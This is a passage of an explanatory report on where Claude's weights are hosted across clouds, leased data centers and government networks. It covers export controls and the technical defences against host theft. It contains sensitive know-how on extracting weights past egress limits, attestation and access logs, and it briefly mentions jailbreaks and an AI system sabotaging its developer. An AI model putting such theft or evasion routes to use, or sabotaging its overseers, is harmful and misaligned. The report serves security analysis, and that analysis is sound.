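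Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, places Nscale's 460 MW at the Monarch Compute Campus, and *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) places that campus in West Virginia. Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026), summarizing a Reuters story, reports that the cloud company Lambda will install Nvidia chips for Anthropic at a site of about 350 MW that Hut 8 is developing in Texas. Anthropic will therefore depend on both companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, mentions another deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in GPUs.

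Volta is the newest of these suppliers. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a six-year agreement with the company, which had just launched. Forkast says Volta is seven months old and describes it as the basis of Anthropic's European capacity, supported by a $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan. The letter protects against a failure to pay, but it is not evidence that such a young company can protect a model.

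AMD, like Nvidia, sells chips for others to run. Forkast reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and supply 2 GW of its MI450 chips, starting in the first half of 2027. It is unclear who will host them. Anthropic could put some in its leased buildings, which Global Data Center Hub notes can take whichever chips arrive when the buildings are finished. But 2 GW is about five times the size of the Kentucky campus. That campus also won't open until the second half of 2027, so the first AMD chips will have to go somewhere else.

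## Cloud regions, countries and government networks where Claude runs

The data centers that Anthropic leases for its own use are mostly in the United States, as far as the companies have disclosed. Claude runs much more widely on the cloud model platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies divide their clouds into regions, which are named geographic groups of data centers, and tell customers which models they can use from each one. That documentation is the best public evidence of copies outside the United States, but it describes the path of a customer's request, so readers have to infer where the weights are.

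### Which models each platform offers

Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* lists 21 models, including the newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The guide names Google as the operator, so Google itself runs the copies on its model platform, now called Agent Platform. Anthropic manages a second service on Google Cloud, as it does on AWS.

Google marks the Mythos models as having limited availability, but that limit applies to customers and is little evidence of where the weights are. Anthropic's November announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 describes them as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If those safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, any host that serves Fable 5.2 already holds the weights of Mythos 5.2.

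| | Amazon Bedrock | Google's platform | Microsoft Foundry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the models | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Newest Opus model confirmed | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
| Fable models | 5 and 5.1 (5.2 not confirmed) | 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Only on Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Mythos models | Not confirmed | 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for approved customers | Only on Anthropic's infrastructure |
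| Single regions customers could call | 5 in 3 countries (Sonnet 4 with global routing, 2025) | 3 in 3 countries (Opus 4.5); none for Opus 5 | 2 in 2 countries (mid-2026) |
| Widest area for processing | Any commercial AWS region | Any Google region with capacity | Any Azure region with the model, or outside Azure |

The region counts are for different models and dates, so they give only a rough idea of each platform's reach. A mid-2026 version of Microsoft's setup guide lists two regions, East US 2 and Sweden Central.

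AWS and Google need the weights before they can sell a new model, but Microsoft doesn't. Microsoft offered Fable 5 in Foundry while it was still Anthropic's latest model, but Foundry's Azure option still lacked it in late November. So a simultaneous launch on every platform doesn't mean that every cloud company had received the weights by then.

### What a region listing proves

A request has to go to a copy of the model that is already loaded. With in-region routing, that copy has to be in the region the customer called. Geographic routing allows any region in a larger area, such as the European Union, and global routing allows almost any region in the world.

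An in-region listing is strong evidence of a copy in that region, since the model can't run there without one. A geographic listing shows that at least one copy is somewhere in that area. A global listing shows only that a copy exists somewhere.

AWS began routing Claude requests globally in September 2025, starting with Claude Sonnet 4. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) explains that spreading requests over more regions helps customers handle bursts of traffic. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, customers could at first send these requests from Oregon, Virginia, Ohio, Ireland and Tokyo, and AWS could process them in any of its commercial regions.

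"Commercial" regions include those in Brazil, South Africa and Bahrain, but not the regions that AWS isolates for the US government or those in China, which Chinese companies operate. Under the list, AWS is allowed to process requests in Brazil, South Africa and Bahrain, but it may not have loaded Sonnet 4 in any of them, because it needs copies only in enough regions to handle the traffic.

Announcements that Claude is available in a country can also mislead readers about where its weights are kept. According to an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, customers in Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Indonesia can use Claude Opus 4.6 through global routing. AWS could open all five markets without adding a copy of the weights in any of them. AWS also promises in the article that stored data, such as logs, will stay in the region the customer called. That promise covers the customer's files,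 not Claude's weights, which must be wherever the processing happens.

Google Cloud advises customers who need processing in a particular place to avoid its global endpoint, because they "can't control or know" which region handles a request. Its documentation for Claude Opus 5 gives customers a choice of United States, Europe or global routing, but also lists the Singapore region under machine-learning processing. Google probably has a copy of Opus 5 in Singapore that customers can reach only through the global endpoint.

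Google Cloud has offered Claude Opus 4.5 in single regions in Ohio, Belgium and Singapore. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* includes a routing option for Japan alone, and AWS has a similar one for Australia. Copies of Claude have therefore been in at least four countries (the United States, Belgium, Singapore and Japan) and very likely in Australia too. The number is probably higher, because AWS also routes Claude requests among its regions in the European Union.

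Newer models are harder to locate. Google's single-region endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, and AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists geographic and global routing on Bedrock's older interface but no in-region option. Google charges 10% more for regional and multi-region processing than for global. Wider routing lets a cloud company pool scarce chips and might let it keep the newest models at fewer sites, but these listings are also consistent with there being a copy in every region.

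### A request from a European region

When a company in Dublin uses Claude, where the model runs depends on which platform and routing option the company picks.

| The company's choice | Where the copy that answers could be |
| --- | --- |
| Google, Belgium region (older models only) | Belgium |
| Google, EU multi-region | Any Google region in the EU that has the model |
| Google, global | Any Google region in the world that has the model |
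| Bedrock, Ireland only (if the model allows it) | Ireland |
| Bedrock, EU routing | Any AWS region in the EU group that has the model |
| Bedrock, global, called from Ireland | Any commercial AWS region that has the model |
| Foundry, Sweden, hosted on Azure | Any Azure region in the world that has the model |
| Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure, possibly at Amazon or Google |

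InfoQ reported that Claude models hosted on Azure are available from Sweden, but only as a "Global Standard" deployment, so the processing can happen anywhere. The Dublin company would send its request to a European address, but a machine in Virginia might answer it.

Microsoft says the only narrower option for Claude in Foundry is a US data zone. OpenAI's models on Azure have an EU data zone, so Azure can confine processing to Europe. Claude may lack an EU zone because Azure has too few copies of it in Europe, or because Anthropic runs the service and hasn't set one up. Copilot's move into the EU Data Boundary will require copies of Claude in Europe, but Foundry's customers won't necessarily be able to use them.

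The company's choice only affects which copy handles its requests. If it pays Google extra to keep those requests in the EU, the copies in Ohio and Singapore stay where they are.

### Government regions and classified networks

The cloud companies also run separate regions for the US government. AWS GovCloud, for example, has two US regions for agencies and contractors with sensitive but mostly unclassified data, and AWS staffs them with US citizens. AWS runs other regions for secret and top-secret work, and these have no connection to the public internet.

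Claude has run in both government cloud regions and classified environments. Amazon Bedrock offered some Claude models in AWS GovCloud by 2025. In November 2024, Anthropic, AWS and Palantir announced that Claude would run in a Palantir system hosted on AWS and approved for data up to the secret level. Palantir is a data analysis company with many defense and intelligence customers. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said that agencies were already using them in classified environments.

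AWS ran the infrastructure under the Palantir system, and Palantir ran the software around the model. Anthropic probably has less control over copies on such networks than over any others. Its staff can't remotely monitor a disconnected network or delete a model from it. But the disconnection makes it much harder for a thief to get the weights out.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military up to six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. In June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still described the company as on a Pentagon blacklist.

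An order to stop using Claude doesn't delete the weights. On a classified network, the government and its contractors decide when to delete a copy, and Anthropic would have to take their word that they had deleted it. It is uncertain whether every copy has been removed from those networks.

The designation didn't end all federal use of Claude. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that in June the government cleared more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, to receive Mythos 5. Those agencies could use the model through an ordinary commercial region, so the clearance doesn't show that a government network has a copy.

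### The 2025 export rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers US export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (ones whose weights the developer keeps private) to any country. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations.

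The rule didn't forbid hosting abroad. The bureau accepted that US developers might need to store models in other countries to serve customers there. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have US headquarters.

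The bureau also planned security conditions for storing weights in places where they were more likely to be diverted to someone the license didn't cover. Singapore, unlike Belgium and Japan, was not on the list of allies, so a copy there would probably have needed extra protection. The rule put no new limits on using a model remotely. The bureau worried about theft because stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

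No company ever had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced two days before the May 15, 2025 deadline that it would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not finished repealing it.

The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule removed most of the 2025 rule, including its export category for model weights. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* also describes the new rule as formalizing the repeal. Copies of Claude abroad therefore no longer fall under any export category written for weights.

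The November rule could still influence who hosts Claude abroad, because it restricts chip exports. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. The rule exempts shipments to qualifying companies with US headquarters, as long as the exporter reports them. Amazon could probably add GPUs for Claude in Singapore without a license. A British company such as Nscale might need one, unless the exemption applied because Anthropic was the end user. In those five countries, the rule makes it easier for Anthropic to use the big American clouds than a newer foreign host.

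### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Before that repeal, the Commerce Department had placed much stricter controls on two of Anthropic's models. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Axios reported that the requirement covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. The department acted after another company, which Axios later identified as Amazon, claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards.

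The letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. AWS presumably had to carry out the shutdown on Bedrock.

The 2025 rule had restricted where companies could send weights but not remote use. Lutnick's letter treated remote use as an export too. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau had taken the opposite position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that a bill pending in Congress would give it authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer sued over the letter, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

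While the controls were in force, they almost certainly limited hosting abroad. Sending Fable 5 to a data center in Belgium would have been an export, so Anthropic or a cloud company would have needed a license to place a new copy there. The effect on copies already abroad is less clear, since leaving a file on a drive is not normally an export and no order to delete them appears in the published accounts.

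The controls may also have complicated hosting inside the United States. US law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if both remain in the country. Giving a cloud company's foreign engineer access to the weights in Virginia might therefore have required a license.

The department loosened the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated June 26, that lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, while Fable 5 remained restricted.

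On June 30, the department ended the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). DW reported that Anthropic would make Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day and had agreed to actively look for security problems and address them. The controls had lasted 18 days.

The department could probably impose similar controls again just as quickly. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June controls and had not needed to. If a future order required Anthropic to remove a model from other countries, AWS and Google would have to delete the copies on their own platforms.

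## Technical protections against the company that runs the machine

Laws and contracts limit what a host may do with a copy of Claude, but technical protections determine what it can do. These protections work best while the weights are in a file and worst while the model is answering requests. Anthropic can enforce some of them itself on a partner's machines, while others depend on the host's cooperation or on features of the chips.

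### From the stored file to the running model

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is typically 32 bytes long, while the weights in the earlier example take up 2 terabytes, so a company that encrypts its weights has far less data to guard. It would normally keep its main keys in a hardware security module, a dedicated device that uses the keys internally and never outputs them.

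Passing terabytes through such a device would be slow, so engineers usually work with two keys. The first encrypts the weights, and the second, which never leaves the key service, encrypts the first. A machine that needs the weights sends the encrypted first key to the service, which decrypts it if the machine has permission. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, points out that reading the weights then requires the service's permission, not just knowledge of a key. The paper also recommends logging every use of the key so the owner can trace an illicit request.

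An encrypted copy is still worth stealing, because a thief can keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. A host that secretly kept the encrypted files after a contract ended would have the same opportunity.

The file can stay encrypted as it travels from storage to the server, usually over a connection that adds its own encryption. Once the model is running, the chips that share it also exchange data constantly. One of AWS's principles for AI hardware is to encrypt every externally accessible link between devices (AWSInsider, 2024).

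When the server loads the model, it decrypts the weights and places them in the accelerators' memory, because the chips have to multiply the actual numbers. There are ways to compute on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the speed and scale that serving a model requires.

Weights are hardest to protect from a host while the model is running. A transfer takes minutes, but a serving machine may hold readable weights in memory for weeks. The operating system's access rules determine which programs and employees can read that memory. Those rules don't restrict the hypervisor or the firmware, which the host often controls.

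AWS protects customers' data from its own staff by removing the tools they would need to access it. Its servers use Nitro, a combination of custom cards, a small hypervisor and a security chip. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) states that no mechanism lets any person or system log in to the host machines or read customers' memory, and that the design also protects data on AI accelerators. AWS includes this restriction on access in its service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023, before AWS released its Trainium2 accelerator in late 2024.

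AWS has since produced a machine-checked proof, 330,000 lines long, that a new isolation program prevents one virtual machine from reading another's data. The proof is strong evidence that an attacker couldn't read Claude's weights by renting a neighboring virtual machine. The program offers weaker protection against AWS itself, which could replace it.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic described a set of more than 100 new security controls. It considered one of them unusual and experimental, a limit on how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. Model weights are very large, so even a moderate limit can make stealing them slow. For the 2-terabyte example:

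2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per second = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days

An unrestricted 100-gigabit link would carry the same file in under three minutes. A lower bandwidth limit gives the security team time to notice unusual traffic and block it. A thief could halve the transfer time by rounding the weights so that the file is half as large. Anthropic did not publish its limits.

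The limit can be much tighter for one machine than for a whole site. A token is about 4 bytes of English text, so a server that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 40 kilobytes of text a second. At that rate, a 2-terabyte file would take more than a year and a half to send. But 10,000 such servers together send out 400 megabytes a second, at which rate the file would take about 83 minutes. A site needs both kinds of limit, because a thief could divide the file among many machines. A hundred machines sending 10 megabytes a second each could send it in 33 minutes.

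Some legitimate transfers move as much data as a theft of the weights would. Machines that generate rollouts keep receiving updated weights, and engineers sometimes move checkpoints between sites. Monitoring software therefore can't detect theft by transfer size alone and also has to check where the data is going.

In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them until stealing a model undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into its systems. It also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

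Bandwidth limits mainly protect against outside intruders and Anthropic's own employees, and are much less useful against a host. The host usually runs the physical network, so it could send data by a route that Anthropic's software doesn't monitor. Its staff could also copy the weights to a drive and carry it out of the building.

### Approvals, allow-lists and change control

Anthropic requires two-party control for employee access to the weights. An employee must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who took over one employee's account would still need to deceive or compromise someone else.

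Software allow-lists block every program that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic described using them on its own devices, where they make it harder for malicious software to steal an employee's login. Anthropic also applies change control to the code that handles weights and security. Some changes to this code need extra reviewers, every change needs a cryptographic signature, and designated teams are responsible for its critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

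Anthropic can apply all of these rules to its own employees and software on a machine it rents, but it can't require a host's administrator to get an Anthropic employee's approval before changing the firmware. Where the cloud company runs the model, as on Bedrock, Anthropic also has to rely on that company's rules for the serving software.

| Protection | Machines that Anthropic rents | Copies that a cloud company runs |
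| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption of stored files | Anthropic can enforce it if it holds the keys | The cloud company enforces it |
| Two-party approval | Anthropic can enforce it for its own staff | The cloud company enforces it for its staff |
| Software allow-lists | Anthropic can enforce them in its own operating system, but not in the layers beneath | The cloud company enforces them |
| Change control | Anthropic can enforce it for its own code, but not for the host's firmware or hypervisor | Anthropic controls only what it hands over |
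| Limits on outgoing traffic | Anthropic can limit its own software's traffic, but not the host's network | The cloud company enforces them |

Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls. Its summary of these controls includes code review by several people, audit logs and approval before anyone deploys a model. The summary doesn't include bandwidth limits or confidential computing, but it isn't exhaustive, and a contract could require both.

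### Confidential computing step by step

With confidential computing, the processor enforces the rule against reading the weights, so the protection no longer depends on the host's system software. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose, a server obtains the weights as follows.

1. The host's software starts an enclave, an isolated area of the machine. The hardware stops the operating system and the hypervisor from reading the enclave's memory, and it turns off the debugging tools that could reveal what is happening inside.
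2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and of the code that started the machine. Changing even one byte of that software would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a secret key of its own. The signed document, called an attestation, also contains a new public key that the enclave has just created.
4. The enclave sends the attestation to the model owner's key service. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software.
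5. If they match, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the enclave can decrypt the reply.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The host relays these messages and stores the files, but it sees only encrypted data. If it altered the enclave's software to copy the weights, the fingerprint would change and the service would not release the key.

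This process has to cover the accelerator too. Some accelerators can create their own protected area and decrypt the weights there. Others have to rely on the main processor's enclave, with hardware rules that let only that enclave use the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the second method "is not airtight", because the weights cross from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted.

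Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. A program with a hidden function for copying weights would pass the check if someone had approved it. The paper therefore recommends that the model owner and the host both inspect the source code and that each be able to rebuild exactly the same program from it. If the host alone builds the program, the model owner can't be sure that nobody added something.

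By that standard, the attestation in Bedrock's Mantle engine gives Anthropic limited assurance unless Anthropic can inspect and rebuild the software.

The owner also has to withdraw approval from old versions of an enclave program. If engineers fixed a flaw but the key service still accepted the earlier version, an attacker could run that version and receive the key.

### Where the key service should be

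The protection fails if the host can release the key to itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service.

The easiest choice is the cloud company's own key service, in an account that belongs to the model owner. Such services can already check attestations, and AWS has published an example in which its key service releases a key only to a verified enclave. But the cloud company runs the service and could bypass the rules for releasing keys. An intruder who took over the owner's administrator account could also edit those rules and decrypt the weights without breaking into any enclave.

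The owner can instead run the service on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud company. Amazon would then have no control over the keys to the copies it hosts. But the owner has to build the service securely and check the attestations correctly, which the paper describes as difficult engineering. The service also has to communicate with the enclaves over an outside network. Anthropic already works with several cloud companies and could do this, but it hasn't said publicly whether it does.

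In the last option, the key service runs inside the enclave, which creates the key, and the key never leaves. RAND, a research organization, calls for keys like this at its two highest levels of weight security. This option is also the hardest to run. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service would lose its keys if it shut down.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a machine needs to load the weights. That would suit a model with few users, but a fleet with thousands of working copies probably has a machine restarting at almost any time, so its key service would have to stay online.

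### What the design asks of hosts

A host in this design must still protect the secret key that signs attestations from theft, because anyone who had it could make a fake machine look genuine. The host must also make sure that the hardware measures software correctly.

A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic includes restrictions on the host's operators as an optional guarantee. For example, the host can keep its control programs out of the customer's virtual machines and restrict the administration interface, which could let an operator shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service without logging in to it. Outsiders have trouble checking such restrictions, so the paper cites NCC Group's review of Nitro as an example of independent verification.

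According to the paper, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had systems in June 2025 that provided some of these guarantees. It doesn't cover hosts that began working with Anthropic later, such as SpaceX and Fluidstack. The chipmaker's features may matter more for those hosts, because they have published much less about their own.

The design is also limited to serving finished models. It treats training as a separate problem, so it doesn't protect Anthropic's checkpoints or unreleased models. It doesn't protect backups either. If an unencrypted copy remains in ordinary storage after engineers prepare a model for serving, a thief can take that copy without breaching the enclave.

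### Trainium, TPU and Nvidia systems in late 2026

Support for confidential computing varies greatly among the chips that run Claude. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* found at the start of this year that Nvidia's GPUs appeared to be the only accelerators with the feature on the chip itself.

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs in 2023 with the H100. That version blocks unauthorized access to the GPU's memory but doesn't encrypt the contents, and it can't protect large training runs. The newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the traffic between chips that share a model, which matters for any model too large for one GPU. Nvidia reports that Blackwell can serve models at up to 98% of normal speed with the protection on. Even if that is a best case, speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using it.

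NVIDIA markets confidential computing as protection against theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner, which it describes as the biggest risk for companies that provide models. Microsoft and SpaceX both use Blackwell GPUs, so Anthropic could use the feature at either host if the servers are set up for it.

The security of weights on Trainium depends more heavily on Amazon. Jang found no public evidence that Trainium encrypts its memory on the chip as Nvidia's feature does. AWS describes memory encryption for its general-purpose processors, and its published example of releasing a key to an enclave ran a model on one of those, not on Trainium. AWS can prove which software a virtual machine is running before the machine decrypts the weights, and Nitro is meant to keep AWS's staff out afterward. AWS's chief executive highlighted Trainium4, among other hardware, on December 1 (Haranas,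 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*), but it is unclear whether the chip adds confidential computing.

A Google representative confirmed to Jang in October 2025 that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing on the chip. A month later, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) described a "hardened TPU platform" with comparable protections, starting with the Trillium generation. Employees can't open a command line on these machines, which run only software that has passed attestation.

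These accounts can both be right, because Google built the hardened platform to protect its users' data while Gemini models process it. Google's internal systems check the attestations against Google's list of approved software. That helps against a dishonest Google employee, but Anthropic would need to check the attestations itself to be protected from Google as a company. *OpenPcc* notes that outsiders have trouble verifying the system because Google has released neither the source code nor the programs.

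On November 9, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced the TPU 8tx, which Google designed for confidential inference. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* calls it Google's first confidential TPU and reports that its servers run on AMD processors. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the 8tx as "coming soon".

Until the 8tx arrives, Google's cloud relies on other companies' chips for this protection. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes how Apple's private AI service runs there on Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic's leased TPU capacity expands in 2027 and could include the 8tx, though neither Anthropic nor Google has announced that.

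| Hardware | Protection on the accelerator | Who vouches for the machine | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Isolation, attestation and encrypted links between GPUs | Nvidia, for the GPU | Available |
| Amazon Trainium | No on-chip memory encryption found in early 2026 | Amazon | Nitro isolation available; Trainium4 unclear |
| Google Trillium and Ironwood TPUs | Hardened platform for Google's own AI service | Google | Probably not available to customers |
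| Google TPU 8tx | Designed for confidential inference | Google and AMD (probably) | Announced |
| AMD Instinct | None of its own; relies on the server's main processor | AMD | Depends on the server |

Who vouches for the machine matters as much as the encryption. At Microsoft or SpaceX, Nvidia signs the GPU's attestation, so a dishonest host would need Nvidia's help or a flaw in Nvidia's hardware to fake one. On Trainium, Amazon designs the chip, runs the server, signs the attestation and may also run the key service. Even if Anthropic verified every signature, it would still be relying entirely on Amazon's honesty.

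Google has begun to separate these jobs for some customers. According to Lugani and Narjala, Intel can now check a machine in Google's cloud before a key service releases the keys. They mention Nvidia's GPUs in connection with the service but not TPUs, which hold most of Google's copies of Claude.

Anthropic has not said publicly that it serves Claude with this kind of protection on any chip. *OpenPcc* describes Anthropic's 2025 paper as a high-level overview without a deployable system. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch such a service by mid-2027. This is one writer's forecast, but it is consistent with the lack of any announcement. Anthropic might still use parts of the design internally, such as checking a server's software before sending it a key.

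Even if Anthropic turned on confidential computing on every Nvidia GPU, a large share of Claude's copies would still be on Trainium and TPU chips, which have no equivalent. Anthropic could keep its most sensitive models on the better-protected hardware, but it would lose some of the freedom its orchestration layer gives it to move work between chips.

### Attackers who can touch the hardware

Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated some of these protections, including memory encryption and attestation on Intel and AMD processors. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks of their design. Flaws in the main processor's protection also matter for accelerators, because AMD's GPUs depend completely on that protection and Google's hardened TPU platform uses AMD's version for the programs that pass requests to the model.

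Intel and AMD have responded that these features are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia's documentation also excludes them. The cloud companies claim somewhat more protection. Wilson says Nitro's security chip protects against physical attacks and unauthorized firmware changes. Google says it hardens its machines against the physical removal of data, and it also relies on the security of its data centers.

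Guards, cameras and locked racks protect reasonably well against an intruder or a single dishonest technician, but poorly against a dishonest host, because the guards work for the host. Anthropic could insist on choosing or vetting the guards at a building it leases, but at Amazon, Google, Microsoft or SpaceX it has to accept the host's security staff.

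## What Anthropic has promised about copies in partners' data centers

Anthropic can't vet the guards at Amazon's or Google's data centers, but it has made public promises about protecting the weights there. The main ones are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Until February 2026, the policy listed the attackers Anthropic would defend against and applied the same criteria to partners' machines. The current version contains neither the list nor the rule about partners.

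### The attackers in the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, about a week before Anthropic applied the ASL-3 Security Standard to Claude Opus 4. The policy required this standard for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. To meet it, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

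| Attacker | Did Anthropic promise protection? |
| --- | --- |
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist organizations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No |
| State programs that specifically target Anthropic | No |
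| About 10 non-state groups with state-level resources and new methods of attack | No |

Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected its tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. To defend against other attackers, it had to map the likely ways of stealing weights, control and monitor access, secure its supply of hardware and software, and bring in independent experts to test the defenses. It expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on this.

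One clause dealt directly with hosts by requiring Anthropic to document how every model would meet the same criteria, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. But the clause required only documentation, and Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports on safeguards, not the full reports.

If Anthropic had failed to meet the standard, it would have needed equally strong interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If it couldn't find any that reduced the risk enough, it had committed to deleting the weights.

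### The exclusion of insiders in May 2025

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) to reduce most insider risk, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 widened this exclusion to every insider who had access to systems that process weights or could request it, whether or not a government was behind them.

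Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. Its concern about weapons was that large numbers of people would use Claude without filters. It thought they were more likely to do this with a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the filters, than with stolen weights. It also said that relatively few employees could steal a model. For an AI system that does research, it saw the main risk as the system sabotaging Anthropic from within, which doesn't require theft.

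This reasoning is fairly strong for a small group of employees whom Anthropic has hired and vetted. It is weaker for a host's staff, whom Anthropic doesn't supervise and who may be much more numerous. A thief who published the weights would also give many people an unfiltered model at once, so the argument depends on theft being rare.

### Habryka's case that Anthropic was breaking its policy

On November 18, 2025, the day Anthropic announced its Microsoft deal, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, published a detailed challenge. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued from four premises:

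1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, including any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Copies of Claude are in many of those companies' ordinary data centers.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give its espionage team almost unlimited physical access to a machine that holds a copy.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

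If all four are true, Anthropic was exposed to an attacker it had promised to guard against. Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't doing what its policy committed it to do, though he didn't consider the exposure especially reckless.

The policy's text supports the claim that corporate espionage teams were covered, since Anthropic made no exception for teams at its hosts. Habryka considered and rejected the idea that the cloud companies might be among the 10 or so excluded groups with state-level resources. A host doesn't need a new method of attack to reach its own machines, and if Amazon and Google qualified, many more than 10 organizations would too.

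Habryka inferred the weights' locations from the regions where customers could use Claude. Lists of regions can overstate how many sites have a copy, but the argument holds if even one ordinary data center had one, and Amazon and Google certainly had copies in some of theirs. Habryka also included Microsoft, which was premature because Azure didn't host Claude for Foundry's customers until June 2026.

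The claim about executives is more speculative. Habryka suggested that a team acting on such an order could alter the access logs, or redirect network traffic so that a new Claude server started on a different machine. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to have its own cameras or tamper-proof access records at these sites. Even if it did, it would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered the right machines. Anthropic's contracts may give it inspection rights that outsiders don't know about, but an inspector would still depend on the host to show the real layout of the site.

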